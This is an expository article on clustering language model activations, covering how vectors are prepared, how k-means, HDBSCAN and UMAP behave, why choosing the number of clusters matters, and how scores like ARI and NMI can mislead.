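# Clustering language model activations and the problem of choosing the number of clusters

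## What clustering a model's activations involves

Cluster analysis, or clustering, sorts objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the other objects. The analyst supplies the objects and a measure of distance, and an algorithm forms the groups without needing labels. Anthropologists and psychologists began using clustering in the 1930s, and it has since spread to most fields that handle data. Researchers who study language models apply it to activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes text. They hope to learn from the groups, without guessing the categories in advance, which topics, word meanings or steps of reasoning the model distinguishes. The results depend heavily on the number of groups, which many common methods require the analyst to choose.

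### Activations and embeddings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for it. That vector is the token's activation at that layer. BERT, an older model that many of the early studies used, has 12 layers in its base version. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each activation has 2,880 numbers.

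A word's activation vector depends on its context, so "bank" in a sentence about a river and "bank" in a sentence about a loan can fall into different clusters. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact. To get a single vector for a whole sentence, analysts usually average the activations of its tokens. Another option is to use only the last token's activation, as *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) does. In a model trained to predict the next token, the last position is the only one that can draw on the entire text.

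An embedding, unlike an activation, is a single vector for a whole text, usually from a separate model trained to place similar texts close together. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations meant to weaken conspiracy beliefs, clustered embeddings. An AI restated each participant's belief in one sentence, an OpenAI embedding model turned the sentences into vectors, and the vectors fell into topics such as mass surveillance and vaccine harms. Those clusters describe participants' beliefs as one embedding model arranges them, and they are not evidence about the inside of the model that held the conversations. Published work doesn't always keep the two terms separate, and even Doimo and colleagues write "token embeddings" for vectors from hidden layers, so it is worth checking what a study clustered before accepting its main claim.

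Training pushes embeddings with similar meanings closer together, but for activations it is a hypothesis that nearby vectors mean similar things. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) build on earlier findings that words group together in vector space by grammar and meaning. They hypothesise that these groups are concepts the model has learned. There is also a mechanical reason to expect this kind of grouping, since the later layers compute the output from these vectors and will mostly process two tokens with almost identical activations in similar ways.

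### One analysis from start to finish

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. Among other things, the researchers wanted to know whether its activations change around when it settles on a move.

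In one study, researchers split the reasoning behind 1,276 moves into 153,622 sentences and averaged the layer-15 activations within each sentence. They sampled 25,000 of the resulting vectors and compressed each to 100 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. These 100 directions kept 77.84% of the variance. The researchers then rescaled every vector to length one and ran k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, with K set to 12.

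This produces twelve numbered groups, with no description of what they contain. To interpret them, Okcu and colleagues read representative sentences and compared the groups with separately produced labels for what each sentence does, such as reading the grid or concluding. Agreement was poor, with a normalised mutual information (NMI) of 0.131, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean little or none. They therefore kept the clusters as numbers and did not treat them as semantic categories, which seems right. A cluster can still track something in a model's behaviour without matching a category that people have a word for. Cluster 10, for example, accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at which the preferred move became final, against 5.9% of sentences at matching positions in the same decisions.

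Other researchers have a language model interpret the clusters. The naming prompt in *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) lists tokens, states that they "cluster together in the model's activation space", and asks for a label of two to six words for what they have in common. The study uses these labels only for inspection and matching examples, and never gives them to its classifiers. The prompt's wording implies that the tokens have something in common, and a capable model can probably find a phrase for almost any handful of words. Dalvi and colleagues let their human annotators answer that a cluster had no meaning, so a judgment that a cluster did have meaning is stronger evidence.

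### What researchers hope to find

Topics are the most obvious thing to look for in the clusters. *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (2020) ran k-means on token activations and obtained word groups much like those of LDA, a standard statistical topic model. This worked for BERT and GPT-2 but not for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, so a method that works on one model may not work on another. Doimo and colleagues clustered the activations of 9,181 exam questions and checked whether the clusters matched the exam's 57 subjects. Many other topic discovery methods don't use activations. For example, Top2Vec, one of the tools in *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024), clusters document embeddings.

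Dalvi and colleagues sorted about 210,000 token activations from news text into 1,000 groups to find word concepts. Three annotators examined 279 groups from BERT's final layer and judged 243, or 87.1%, to be meaningful. One pair of clusters separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, a distinction that ordinary part-of-speech tags miss. But the standard for "meaningful" was low. Any group of words with a shared linguistic relation counted as a concept, including names of ice-hockey teams and words that begin with "anti".

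A third hope is that clusters will correspond to stages of reasoning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over each sentence of a model's written reasoning. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder, a network that must rebuild each vector from a few entries of a short dictionary, and treated each entry as a cluster. To label each cluster, they gave a language model 100 of its strongest examples and 100 random members and had it name the function those sentences serve. They set the dictionary's size in advance, trying sizes from 5 to 50 entries in steps of five.

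### Two ideas of a cluster

One definition of a cluster is a set of points close to a common centre. The centre is usually the centroid, which is the mean of the cluster's points, and each point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centroid, as in k-means.

A cluster can also be defined as a crowded region surrounded by a sparser one. The statistician Hartigan made this definition precise by treating the data as a sample from an unknown density $f$. For a given threshold $\lambda$, the clusters are the connected pieces of the region where $f(x) \ge \lambda$. As $\lambda$ rises, these pieces shrink, split or disappear. HDBSCAN, a density-based method, relies on this definition, which *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025) outlines.

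For round, well-separated blobs, the two ideas give the same clusters. They differ for a dumbbell-shaped cloud with a density of 10 in its two round ends and 4 in the bar between them. K-means with K = 2 cuts the bar across the middle, and it would make much the same cut if the bar were as dense as the ends. The density idea gives one cluster at $\lambda = 3$ and two at $\lambda = 5$, where the bar falls below the threshold and its points belong to neither cluster. If the bar were as dense as the ends, no threshold would separate them. The density-based clusters therefore depend on the bar's density, which has little effect on the k-means cut, but they also depend on the choice of $\lambda$.

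A long curved cloud causes a different disagreement. Points spread evenly along a half circle of radius 1 form a single cluster under any density threshold low enough to keep them. Their centroid lies $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ from the circle's centre, about 0.36 from the nearest data point, so it doesn't resemble a typical member of the cluster. With K = 2, k-means splits the arc at its midpoint and puts adjacent points into different clusters.

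Doimo and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models produce such curves, representing days, months and years on circles and cylinders. K-means with K = 4 would cut an even ring of months into four arcs of about three months each, which an analyst could easily interpret as seasons.

### The fixed-K problem

A method set to find K clusters returns K clusters, even when the data contain a different number or none. If k-means is run with K = 12 on points spread evenly over a disc, it divides them into twelve patches, each with its own centroid, and nothing in the output shows that the borders are arbitrary. Hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step into a tree, has the same problem once the analyst cuts the tree at K branches. Dalvi and colleagues produced their 1,000 groups this way.

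If nearby activations tend to mean similar things, a reader will be able to name most clusters even in a perfectly even cloud, because every patch of it will contain related words. The 87.1% is decent evidence that distance in BERT's final layer follows meaning, but it is hardly evidence that there are 1,000 groups or that the data contains a border between any two of them, as natural categories would require. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of hierarchical clustering with 400 clusters and took each centroid to represent a latent concept.

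Researchers sometimes set K using a quantity that has little to do with content. *SARL* (2026) clusters embeddings of the steps in a model's mathematical reasoning into "latent reasoning functions" and sets K to roughly the square root of the number of steps. An answer of 16 steps then has 4 functions and an answer of 100 steps has 10, whatever the steps contain. A study can also cite another study's result to support its number of categories. Venhoff and colleagues found that their quality score kept rising with the number of categories but began to level off at 10 to 20, and *TRACES* (2026) cites that range in support of its own list of 13 to 14 step types. The range describes where the score flattened across preset values of K, and Venhoff and colleagues note that single models can level off lower.

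*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that K, the number of clusters, is two. Jiang and colleagues (2025) had reported that many language models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time form two clusters. The data here are embeddings of model outputs. Over 12 topics, every method that selects its own number of clusters selected more than two. This is evidence against two clusters, but the methods disagreed with one another, so the results do not establish another number. HDBSCAN gave 6 to 17 clusters and a graph-based method gave 4 to 23. A mixture model gave 22 to 41 with 128-dimensional embeddings and 20 to 52 with 256-dimensional embeddings.

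### Scoring clusters against known labels

Where labels exist, researchers mostly report the adjusted Rand index (ARI) or NMI. Both start from a table of counts. Suppose a method sorts twelve exam questions into two clusters:

| | History | Chemistry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Write $n_{ij}$ for the count in row $i$ and column $j$, $a_i$ for the row totals, $b_j$ for the column totals and $N$ for the number of points. The ARI counts pairs of points. In the form that Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, give, slightly rearranged, it is

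$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-E},\qquad S=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\quad P=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\quad Q=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\quad E=\frac{PQ}{\binom N2}.$$

$S$ is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a subject, here 10 + 10 = 20. $P$, the number of pairs that share a cluster, and $Q$, the number that share a subject, are both 30. There are 66 pairs in all, so shuffling would produce an average of $E = 30 \times 30/66 \approx 13.6$ pairs that share both. The ARI is (20 − 13.6)/(30 − 13.6) ≈ 0.39, which may seem low given that ten of the twelve questions are in the right place.

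NMI measures how much a point's cluster reveals about its label:

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I}{\tfrac12(H_a+H_b)},\qquad I=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log\frac{n_{ij}N}{a_ib_j},\qquad H_a=-\sum_i\frac{a_i}{N}\log\frac{a_i}{N},$$

with $H_b$ defined like $H_a$ from the column totals. In the example $I \approx 0.243$ and both entropies equal $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so NMI ≈ 0.35. Gates and Ahn count at least six proposals for the denominator, so two published NMI values are comparable only if they use the same one.

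The trouble with NMI is that it tends to rise with the number of clusters. Small clusters are often pure by luck, and a cluster with one member is always pure. If one ignores the content of the twelve questions and deals them at random into equal groups, the average scores are:

| Random groups | Average NMI | Average ARI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0 |

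Putting each of the twelve questions in its own cluster gives a higher NMI than the sensible clustering above (0.44 versus 0.35). *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) rejects plain NMI for this reason, since random partitions do not score a constant zero. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman add in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) that the usual denominator depends on the algorithm's output, which can change which algorithm looks best.

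Subtracting the score expected by chance, as the ARI does, removes most of this bias. Applying the same correction to mutual information gives adjusted mutual information, though *FastAMI* (2023) reports that this score also favours more clusters when the labels stay fixed. Gates and Ahn point out that the standard correction assumes random clusterings have the same cluster sizes as the real one, whereas repeated runs of k-means produce clusters of very different sizes.

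The bias matters less when there are more points per cluster. Okcu and colleagues computed their score of 0.131 on 20,366 sentences in 12 clusters, where chance contributes almost nothing, so the agreement is real but weak. Errors in the automatic labels may explain part of the low score. When the researchers compared these labels with 152 sentences they had labelled blind, precision was 0.91 for concluding sentences but only 0.32 for sentences that check earlier work. A difference between the number of clusters and the number of label groups also lowers the score. For example, twelve equal clusters, each wholly inside one of four equal label groups, would score 0.72 instead of 1.

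## How the vectors are prepared, and how preparation creates or hides clusters

A clustering algorithm uses only the vectors it receives. Every step that Okcu and colleagues took before k-means, from picking a layer to rescaling, affected the distances between those vectors. Two teams can run the same algorithm with the same K on the same model and text and get different groups because they prepared the vectors differently.

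### Layer and pooling

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, tracked how each data point's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. Their models processed protein sequences and images, so the results carry over to text only by analogy. In the first 40% of the protein models' layers, only about half of a point's neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next. In the long middle stretch of the larger models, over 90% did. Clustering adjacent middle layers should therefore give similar groups, while clustering an early layer may give quite different ones. The final layer may be a poor default, because neighbours shared a protein family or an image class most often in intermediate layers, after the intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point) had peaked and fallen.

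Some analysts combine layers instead. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) describes combining all layers or only the deeper half. A plain average over layers gives the most weight to the layers with the largest values.

Pooling turns the many token vectors of a text into one, and *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 ways to do it, including averaging over named entities only. Taking the mean tends to place long texts closer to the centre of the data than short ones. If the $T$ token vectors of a text varied independently around a common mean, their average would have $1/\sqrt{T}$ the spread of a single token vector, so averages of 100-token texts would scatter a fifth as widely as averages of 4-token texts. Tokens in one text are related, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still produce a dense core of long texts surrounded by sparser short ones. A density-based method could report that core as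 a cluster.

The model uses the last token's activation to predict what comes next, so clustering may separate texts that end in a question mark from texts that end in a full stop, whatever their subject. Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, preserves signals that appear in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers.

Most tests of pooling measure classification. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found last-token pooling best for detecting environmental content and max pooling best for social and governance content. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), last-token and mean pooling came within about 0.015 of each other in F1 (a combined score of precision and recall), but fine-tuning lets a model adapt to the pooling rule, and clustering does not. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding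 in LLMs* (2026) reports that last-token vectors gave patterns similar to those from averaged vectors, but with a weaker signal. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) made the comparison closest to clustering, using adjusted mutual information to score four ways of pooling single words. Averaging a word's own tokens gave the most consistent scores across models. On this evidence, the mean is a reasonable default as long as the texts have similar lengths.

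### A narrow cone and a few huge numbers

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a model's activations pointed evenly in all directions, the similarity between two random words would average about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in its last layer. This crowding into a narrow cone, called anisotropy, makes raw similarities hard to interpret. If random pairs average 0.99, for example, two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are unusually far apart. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average for random pairs from every similarity score.

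Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a handful of coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so one can measure how much each coordinate contributes. In two late layers of the model XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the final layer that coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

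These large coordinates also vary between tokens, so they affect which pairs count as similar, whereas constant ones would add the same amount to every similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities, so the pairs that counted as similar were almost entirely different. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. The dominant coordinates correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, so clustering raw late-layer vectors could easily group tokens by their position in the text.

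Newer models have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position and nearly the same for every input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in middle-layer activations lies along one direction, the first principal component:

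| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing in Qwen. In a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan dropped the 0.8% of activations that were more than five times the median length, and the first component's share of the variance at one early layer fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M it is 5% at the input, about 93% in layers 3 to 5, and 6% after the final normalisation.

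K-means minimises squared distances, so it will place some of its K centres on the few enormous vectors and leave fewer for everything else, though Delisle and Tan did no clustering themselves. Averaging each text's token vectors does not remove the problem. If the first token has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero, the average is about 800 for a 10-token text and 400 for a 20-token text, so the clusters will reflect text length. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The low Llama values are consistent with the table if that sample left out the first token.

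The model relies on the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed it from the output of one early block of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9, while removing a random direction changed nothing. But the dominant direction carries little information about what a text means, so an analyst looking for topics has good reason to remove it before clustering.

### Centring, unit length and standardising

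Centring subtracts the average vector from every vector. This does not change Euclidean distances, so it cannot affect k-means on raw vectors, but it can greatly change cosine similarities. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The distance between the two vectors is 2 both before and after centring.

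Scaling to unit length discards each vector's length and keeps its direction. For unit vectors the squared Euclidean distance equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so k-means groups them by angle. Scaling limits the influence of a few very long vectors but does little about a large offset that all vectors share, so analysts usually centre first. Standard principal component analysis includes centring, so Okcu and colleagues centred the vectors before scaling them.

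A few massive activations can distort the average that centring subtracts. Suppose 0.8% of tokens have the value 8,000 in one coordinate and the rest have 0. The average is 64, so centring moves every ordinary token to −64 in that coordinate and creates a cone where there was none. The analyst has to remove the outliers before computing the average.

Centring vectors and then scaling them to unit length can also create clusters in data that has none. If points are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, these steps put every point at exactly −1 or 1, and any method will find two perfect clusters. The effect is strong when one direction dominates, as in the table above, and weak when many directions have similar variance, because few points then lie near the mean.

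Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarities then matched human judgments of word similarity more closely. How much standardising reorders the similarities depends on the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared LLaMA2's similarities before and after standardising, and the rank correlation was 0.96 for one set of English sentences and 0.65 for another. Standardising can also obscure clusters when a coordinate has high variance because the groups differ on it. If two groups sit at −10 and 10 in one coordinate and every other coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, standardising shrinks the gap from 20 to about 2 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

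### Distances in many dimensions

Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. For pairs of random points from a standard Gaussian cloud, the exact values are:

| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 4.36 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 14.11 | 1.00 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 44.71 | 1.00 | 0.022 |

The mean distance between points grows roughly as $\sqrt{2d}$ while the spread stays near 1, so the ratio of spread to mean falls as $1/\sqrt{2d}$. This effect is called distance concentration. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are the same distance apart to within a few per cent.

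High dimensionality affects density estimates most. A common estimate divides $k$ by the volume of a ball whose radius $r$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. In $d$ dimensions this volume is proportional to $r^d$, so a 1% error in $r$ changes the estimate by about 2% in two dimensions, by a factor of 2.7 in 100 dimensions and by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 dimensions.

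In high dimensions, distances to cluster centres separate clusters much better than distances between individual points. Consider two Gaussian clouds with standard deviation 1 and centres 6 apart. In two dimensions they are plainly separate. In 1,000 dimensions, two points from the same cloud are 44.7 apart on average and two points from different clouds are 45.1 apart, a difference well below the standard deviation of these distances, which is about 1. Many points then have some of their nearest neighbours in the other cloud, and a density-based method will tend to join the two. But a rule that assigns each point to the nearer of the two true centres is still right 99.9% of the time, because only a point's position along the line between the centres affects which one is nearer.

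Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, and this helps. For a Gaussian cloud with variances $\lambda_i$ along its principal directions, the ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{2d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 4,096 directions, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 48 and the ratio is 0.10, compared with 0.011 for equal variances. But a low $d_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't always make distances useful for clustering. When one direction holds 97% of the variance, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1 and distances vary widely, but they mostly reflect which tokens have massive activations.

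It is unclear how much the problem affects real activations. Valeriani and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 5 to 7 in the middle layers of protein models whose vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. But *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that, with outliers removed, Llama-3.1-8B's activations have an effective rank, a measure of how many directions the variation occupies, near 90% of all dimensions. Both results can hold for the same data, since a surface with few dimensions can bend through thousands of directions. On such a surface, distances between close neighbours behave as they would in a low-dimensional space, provided the sample is dense enough to contain them.

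### Principal components

Reducing the vectors to their leading principal components can undo some of this damage. In the example of the two clouds, the variance is 10 along the line through the centres and 1 in every other direction, so with enough data the first component aligns with that line and the two clouds separate. That component accounts for only 1% of the total variance, so the percentage of variance retained is little help in judging whether the reduction has preserved the clusters.

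The percentage is also misleading when one direction dominates. If the first component holds 97% of the variance and the analyst keeps enough components to reach 99%, the analyst discards a third of the variance outside the first component. Delisle and Tan found the same effect in sparse autoencoders. One explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

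Projecting vectors onto principal components never increases the distances between them. The projection can make separate clusters overlap, so two-dimensional plots, such as the one that showed the two clusters of time metaphors, call for caution. It cannot open a gap in a continuous cloud of points, but it can produce false crowding. For example, points spaced evenly around a ring pile up at the two ends when projected onto a line.

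*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of posts on a social network for AI agents, reduced text embeddings from 384 to 50 dimensions, which kept 71.1% of the variance for comments and 59.1% for posts. The lost variance did not affect the neighbour relations passed to the next step, UMAP, because the study had already found each text's nearest neighbours in the full 384-dimensional space.

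### UMAP and false gaps

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) reduces vectors to a few dimensions in two stages. It first links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k=15$ by default, and gives each link a weight:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance from point $i$ to its neighbour $j$, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from point $i$ add up to $\log_2 k$, about 3.9. It then merges the two weights of each pair into one. In the second stage, it arranges the points in the low-dimensional space by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

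The first stage removes most information about density. A point with neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2 gets the same weights as one with neighbours at 10, 15 and 20, because $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ grow in proportion. The second stage can then open gaps where a continuous cloud is thin. Few links cross a thin stretch, so the points on either side move towards their own linked neighbours, and the repulsion between unlinked pairs pushes the two sides apart.

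Even so, reducing text embeddings with UMAP and then clustering them with HDBSCAN is common. *PRISM-X* (2026) used UMAP to reduce embeddings from 3,072 dimensions to 20. Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026), in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, reduced theirs from 4,096 dimensions to five, the standard setting in the topic-discovery tool BERTopic. They justified using so few dimensions by the need to limit computation.

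The best case for running UMAP before clustering comes from umap-learn's own documentation. *Using UMAP for Clustering* works through 70,000 images of handwritten digits. HDBSCAN on 50 principal components assigned only 17% of the images to clusters and left the rest as noise. The clusters were almost perfect on that 17%, with an ARI of 0.998. After UMAP had reduced the images to two dimensions, HDBSCAN with the same settings assigned 99% of them to clusters, with an ARI of 0.92 over all images. K-means on the raw pixels had an ARI of 0.37, even with the correct K of 10. The same page warns that UMAP does not fully preserve density and can split clusters. It recommends more neighbours than the default because small values can turn noise into fine-grained groups.

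*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that UMAP does not invent structure. On image features from ten object classes, UMAP raised clustering accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8%. On a mix of web image collections that differ little in content, accuracy was lower, rising from 40.0% to 47.0%. These scores measure agreement with known labels, so they show that UMAP helps recover groups that exist, but they would hardly change if UMAP also created a false gap elsewhere in the data.

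A study of a neural radio receiver suggests that UMAP can tear continuous data into separate clusters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered the receiver's internal features with and without UMAP. With UMAP, about 24,000 samples fell into 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without it, about 19,000 samples fell into 139 clusters that were easier to interpret, some of them at the low and high ends of signal quality. Tearing is only a suspected cause, and interpretability is a subjective criterion, but an eightfold difference in the number of clusters is hard to dismiss. Letting HDBSCAN choose the number of clusters therefore does not avoid the fixed-K problem if UMAP comes first, because UMAP's settings help determine that number.

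UMAP also involves chance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that runs with identical settings can produce different visual artefacts. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, could rank the resulting pictures but could not identify the artefacts, because it used only the projected points. Comparing each point's neighbours before and after the projection revealed them.

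There is little evidence for language model activations. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) applied UMAP repeatedly to the activations of GPT-2 and LLaMa. The main pattern, a separation between the outputs of two kinds of network component, appeared every time. Some LLaMa runs also produced small groups of outliers, some of which were artefacts. Outliers from two different samples landed almost on top of each other although their original vectors had low cosine similarity, a measure that ignores vector length. The researchers ruled out large activations as the cause.

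Analysts can also avoid clustering the distorted layout. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) clusters the data first and then draws each cluster. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) keeps the neighbour graph from UMAP's first stage and analyses it directly. False gaps from the later layout stage cannot affect the result, but the graph still depends on the number of neighbours, $k$, and on earlier decisions about layer, pooling and scaling.

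## How partitioning methods divide the space

A partitioning method puts every vector into one of K groups, and the analyst chooses K beforehand. K-means is the standard example. Most other partitioning methods that researchers have applied to language models keep its objective or loosen one of its assumptions.

### The k-means objective

Write $S_1,\dots,S_K$ for the clusters and $\mu_k$ for the centroid of $S_k$. K-means tries to make the total squared distance between points and their centroids as small as possible:

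$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x\in S_k}\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2.$$

The usual algorithm, which Stuart Lloyd developed at Bell Labs in 1957 for coding signals, starts with K provisional centroids and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of its points.

Neither step can increase $J$. The first assigns each point to its nearest center, and the second moves each center to the mean of its points, which minimizes their total squared distance to the center. Since there are finitely many ways to divide the points, the assignments eventually stop changing.

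The border between two clusters consists of the points that are equally far from both centroids. If we set the two squared distances equal and expand them, the term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ cancels, which leaves

$$2(\mu_2-\mu_1)\cdot x=\lVert\mu_2\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2.$$

This equation is linear in $x$, so the border is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). It crosses the line between the centroids at a right angle, at the midpoint between them. The equation has no term for the density of the data near the border, so the border can run through either an empty gap or the most crowded part of the data.

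### Uneven groups and unlucky starts

Because the border lies midway between centroids, k-means does badly when one group is much wider than another. Suppose 1,000 points lie evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, and another 100 lie very close to 12. With K = 2, separating the two groups gives $J\approx 8{,}300$. K-means cuts the line at about 5.8, which puts 42% of the wide group with the tight one and lowers $J$ to about 3,600. This cut is the global minimum of $J$, so a better search would not help.

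In a language, a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026), a study of recovering a vocabulary without labels, reports that k-means fits this pattern poorly because it tends to produce clusters of similar size. In all three languages tested, methods that build clusters from the bottom up recovered more of the distinct words than k-means did.

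The result can also depend on the starting centroids. For four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, the best two clusters are the left pair and the right pair, with $J=1$. But if the starting centroids are the two left points, k-means puts the top pair in one cluster and the bottom pair in the other and stops there, with $J=16$. Choosing two of the four points at random as starting centroids leads to this result a third of the time.

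Finding the best division is NP-hard even for K = 2, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Analysts therefore run k-means several times and keep the result with the lowest $J$. Many also use k-means++, which picks each new starting centroid with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest one already chosen. In the rectangle, this cuts the chance of the bad result from a third to about 3%.

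The starting points of k-means hardly matter for some purposes. Yu, Garg and colleagues clustered last-layer token activations from three random starts and measured how much removing a cluster's direction changed a model's confidence in its prediction. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, the standard deviation between starts was at most 0.003. The clusters themselves may still have differed, because different clusterings can produce similar scores.

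### Points spread evenly on a line

Suppose the points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, so the data contain no clusters. K-means still cuts the line into K equal segments. Each border lies midway between two centroids, and each centroid is the midpoint of its own segment, so neighbouring segments have the same length.

Points spread evenly over a segment of length $L$ have a variance of $L^2/12$. The variance is 1/12 for the whole line and $1/(12K^2)$ within each segment, so the clusters explain a share of the variance equal to

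$$1-\frac{1}{K^2}.$$

| K | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

When activations are spread evenly along a line, k-means with k = 4 cuts the line into four roughly equal segments. These clusters explain about 94% of the variance, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of four separate groups. Repeating the analysis would not expose the mistake, because there is only one way to cut the line into four equal segments, and k-means gives almost the same answer from any starting points.

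A real gap in the data can raise the explained variance less than adding a cluster does. If we remove all the points between 0.4 and 0.6, the line has two separate groups, and k-means with K = 2 explains 87% of the variance, up from 75% for the unbroken line. On the unbroken line, k-means with K = 3 explains 89%.

The percentage of variance explained also depends on the number of dimensions, even for points spread evenly inside a cube, which have no clusters. In ten dimensions, halving every side of the cube gives 1,024 smaller cubes, which together explain 75% of the variance. In 100 dimensions, 1,024 pieces are only enough to halve ten of the sides, and they explain 7.5%.

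### Ward's method

Ward's method starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters, always choosing the pair whose merger increases $J$ least. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ points, the increase is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2.$$

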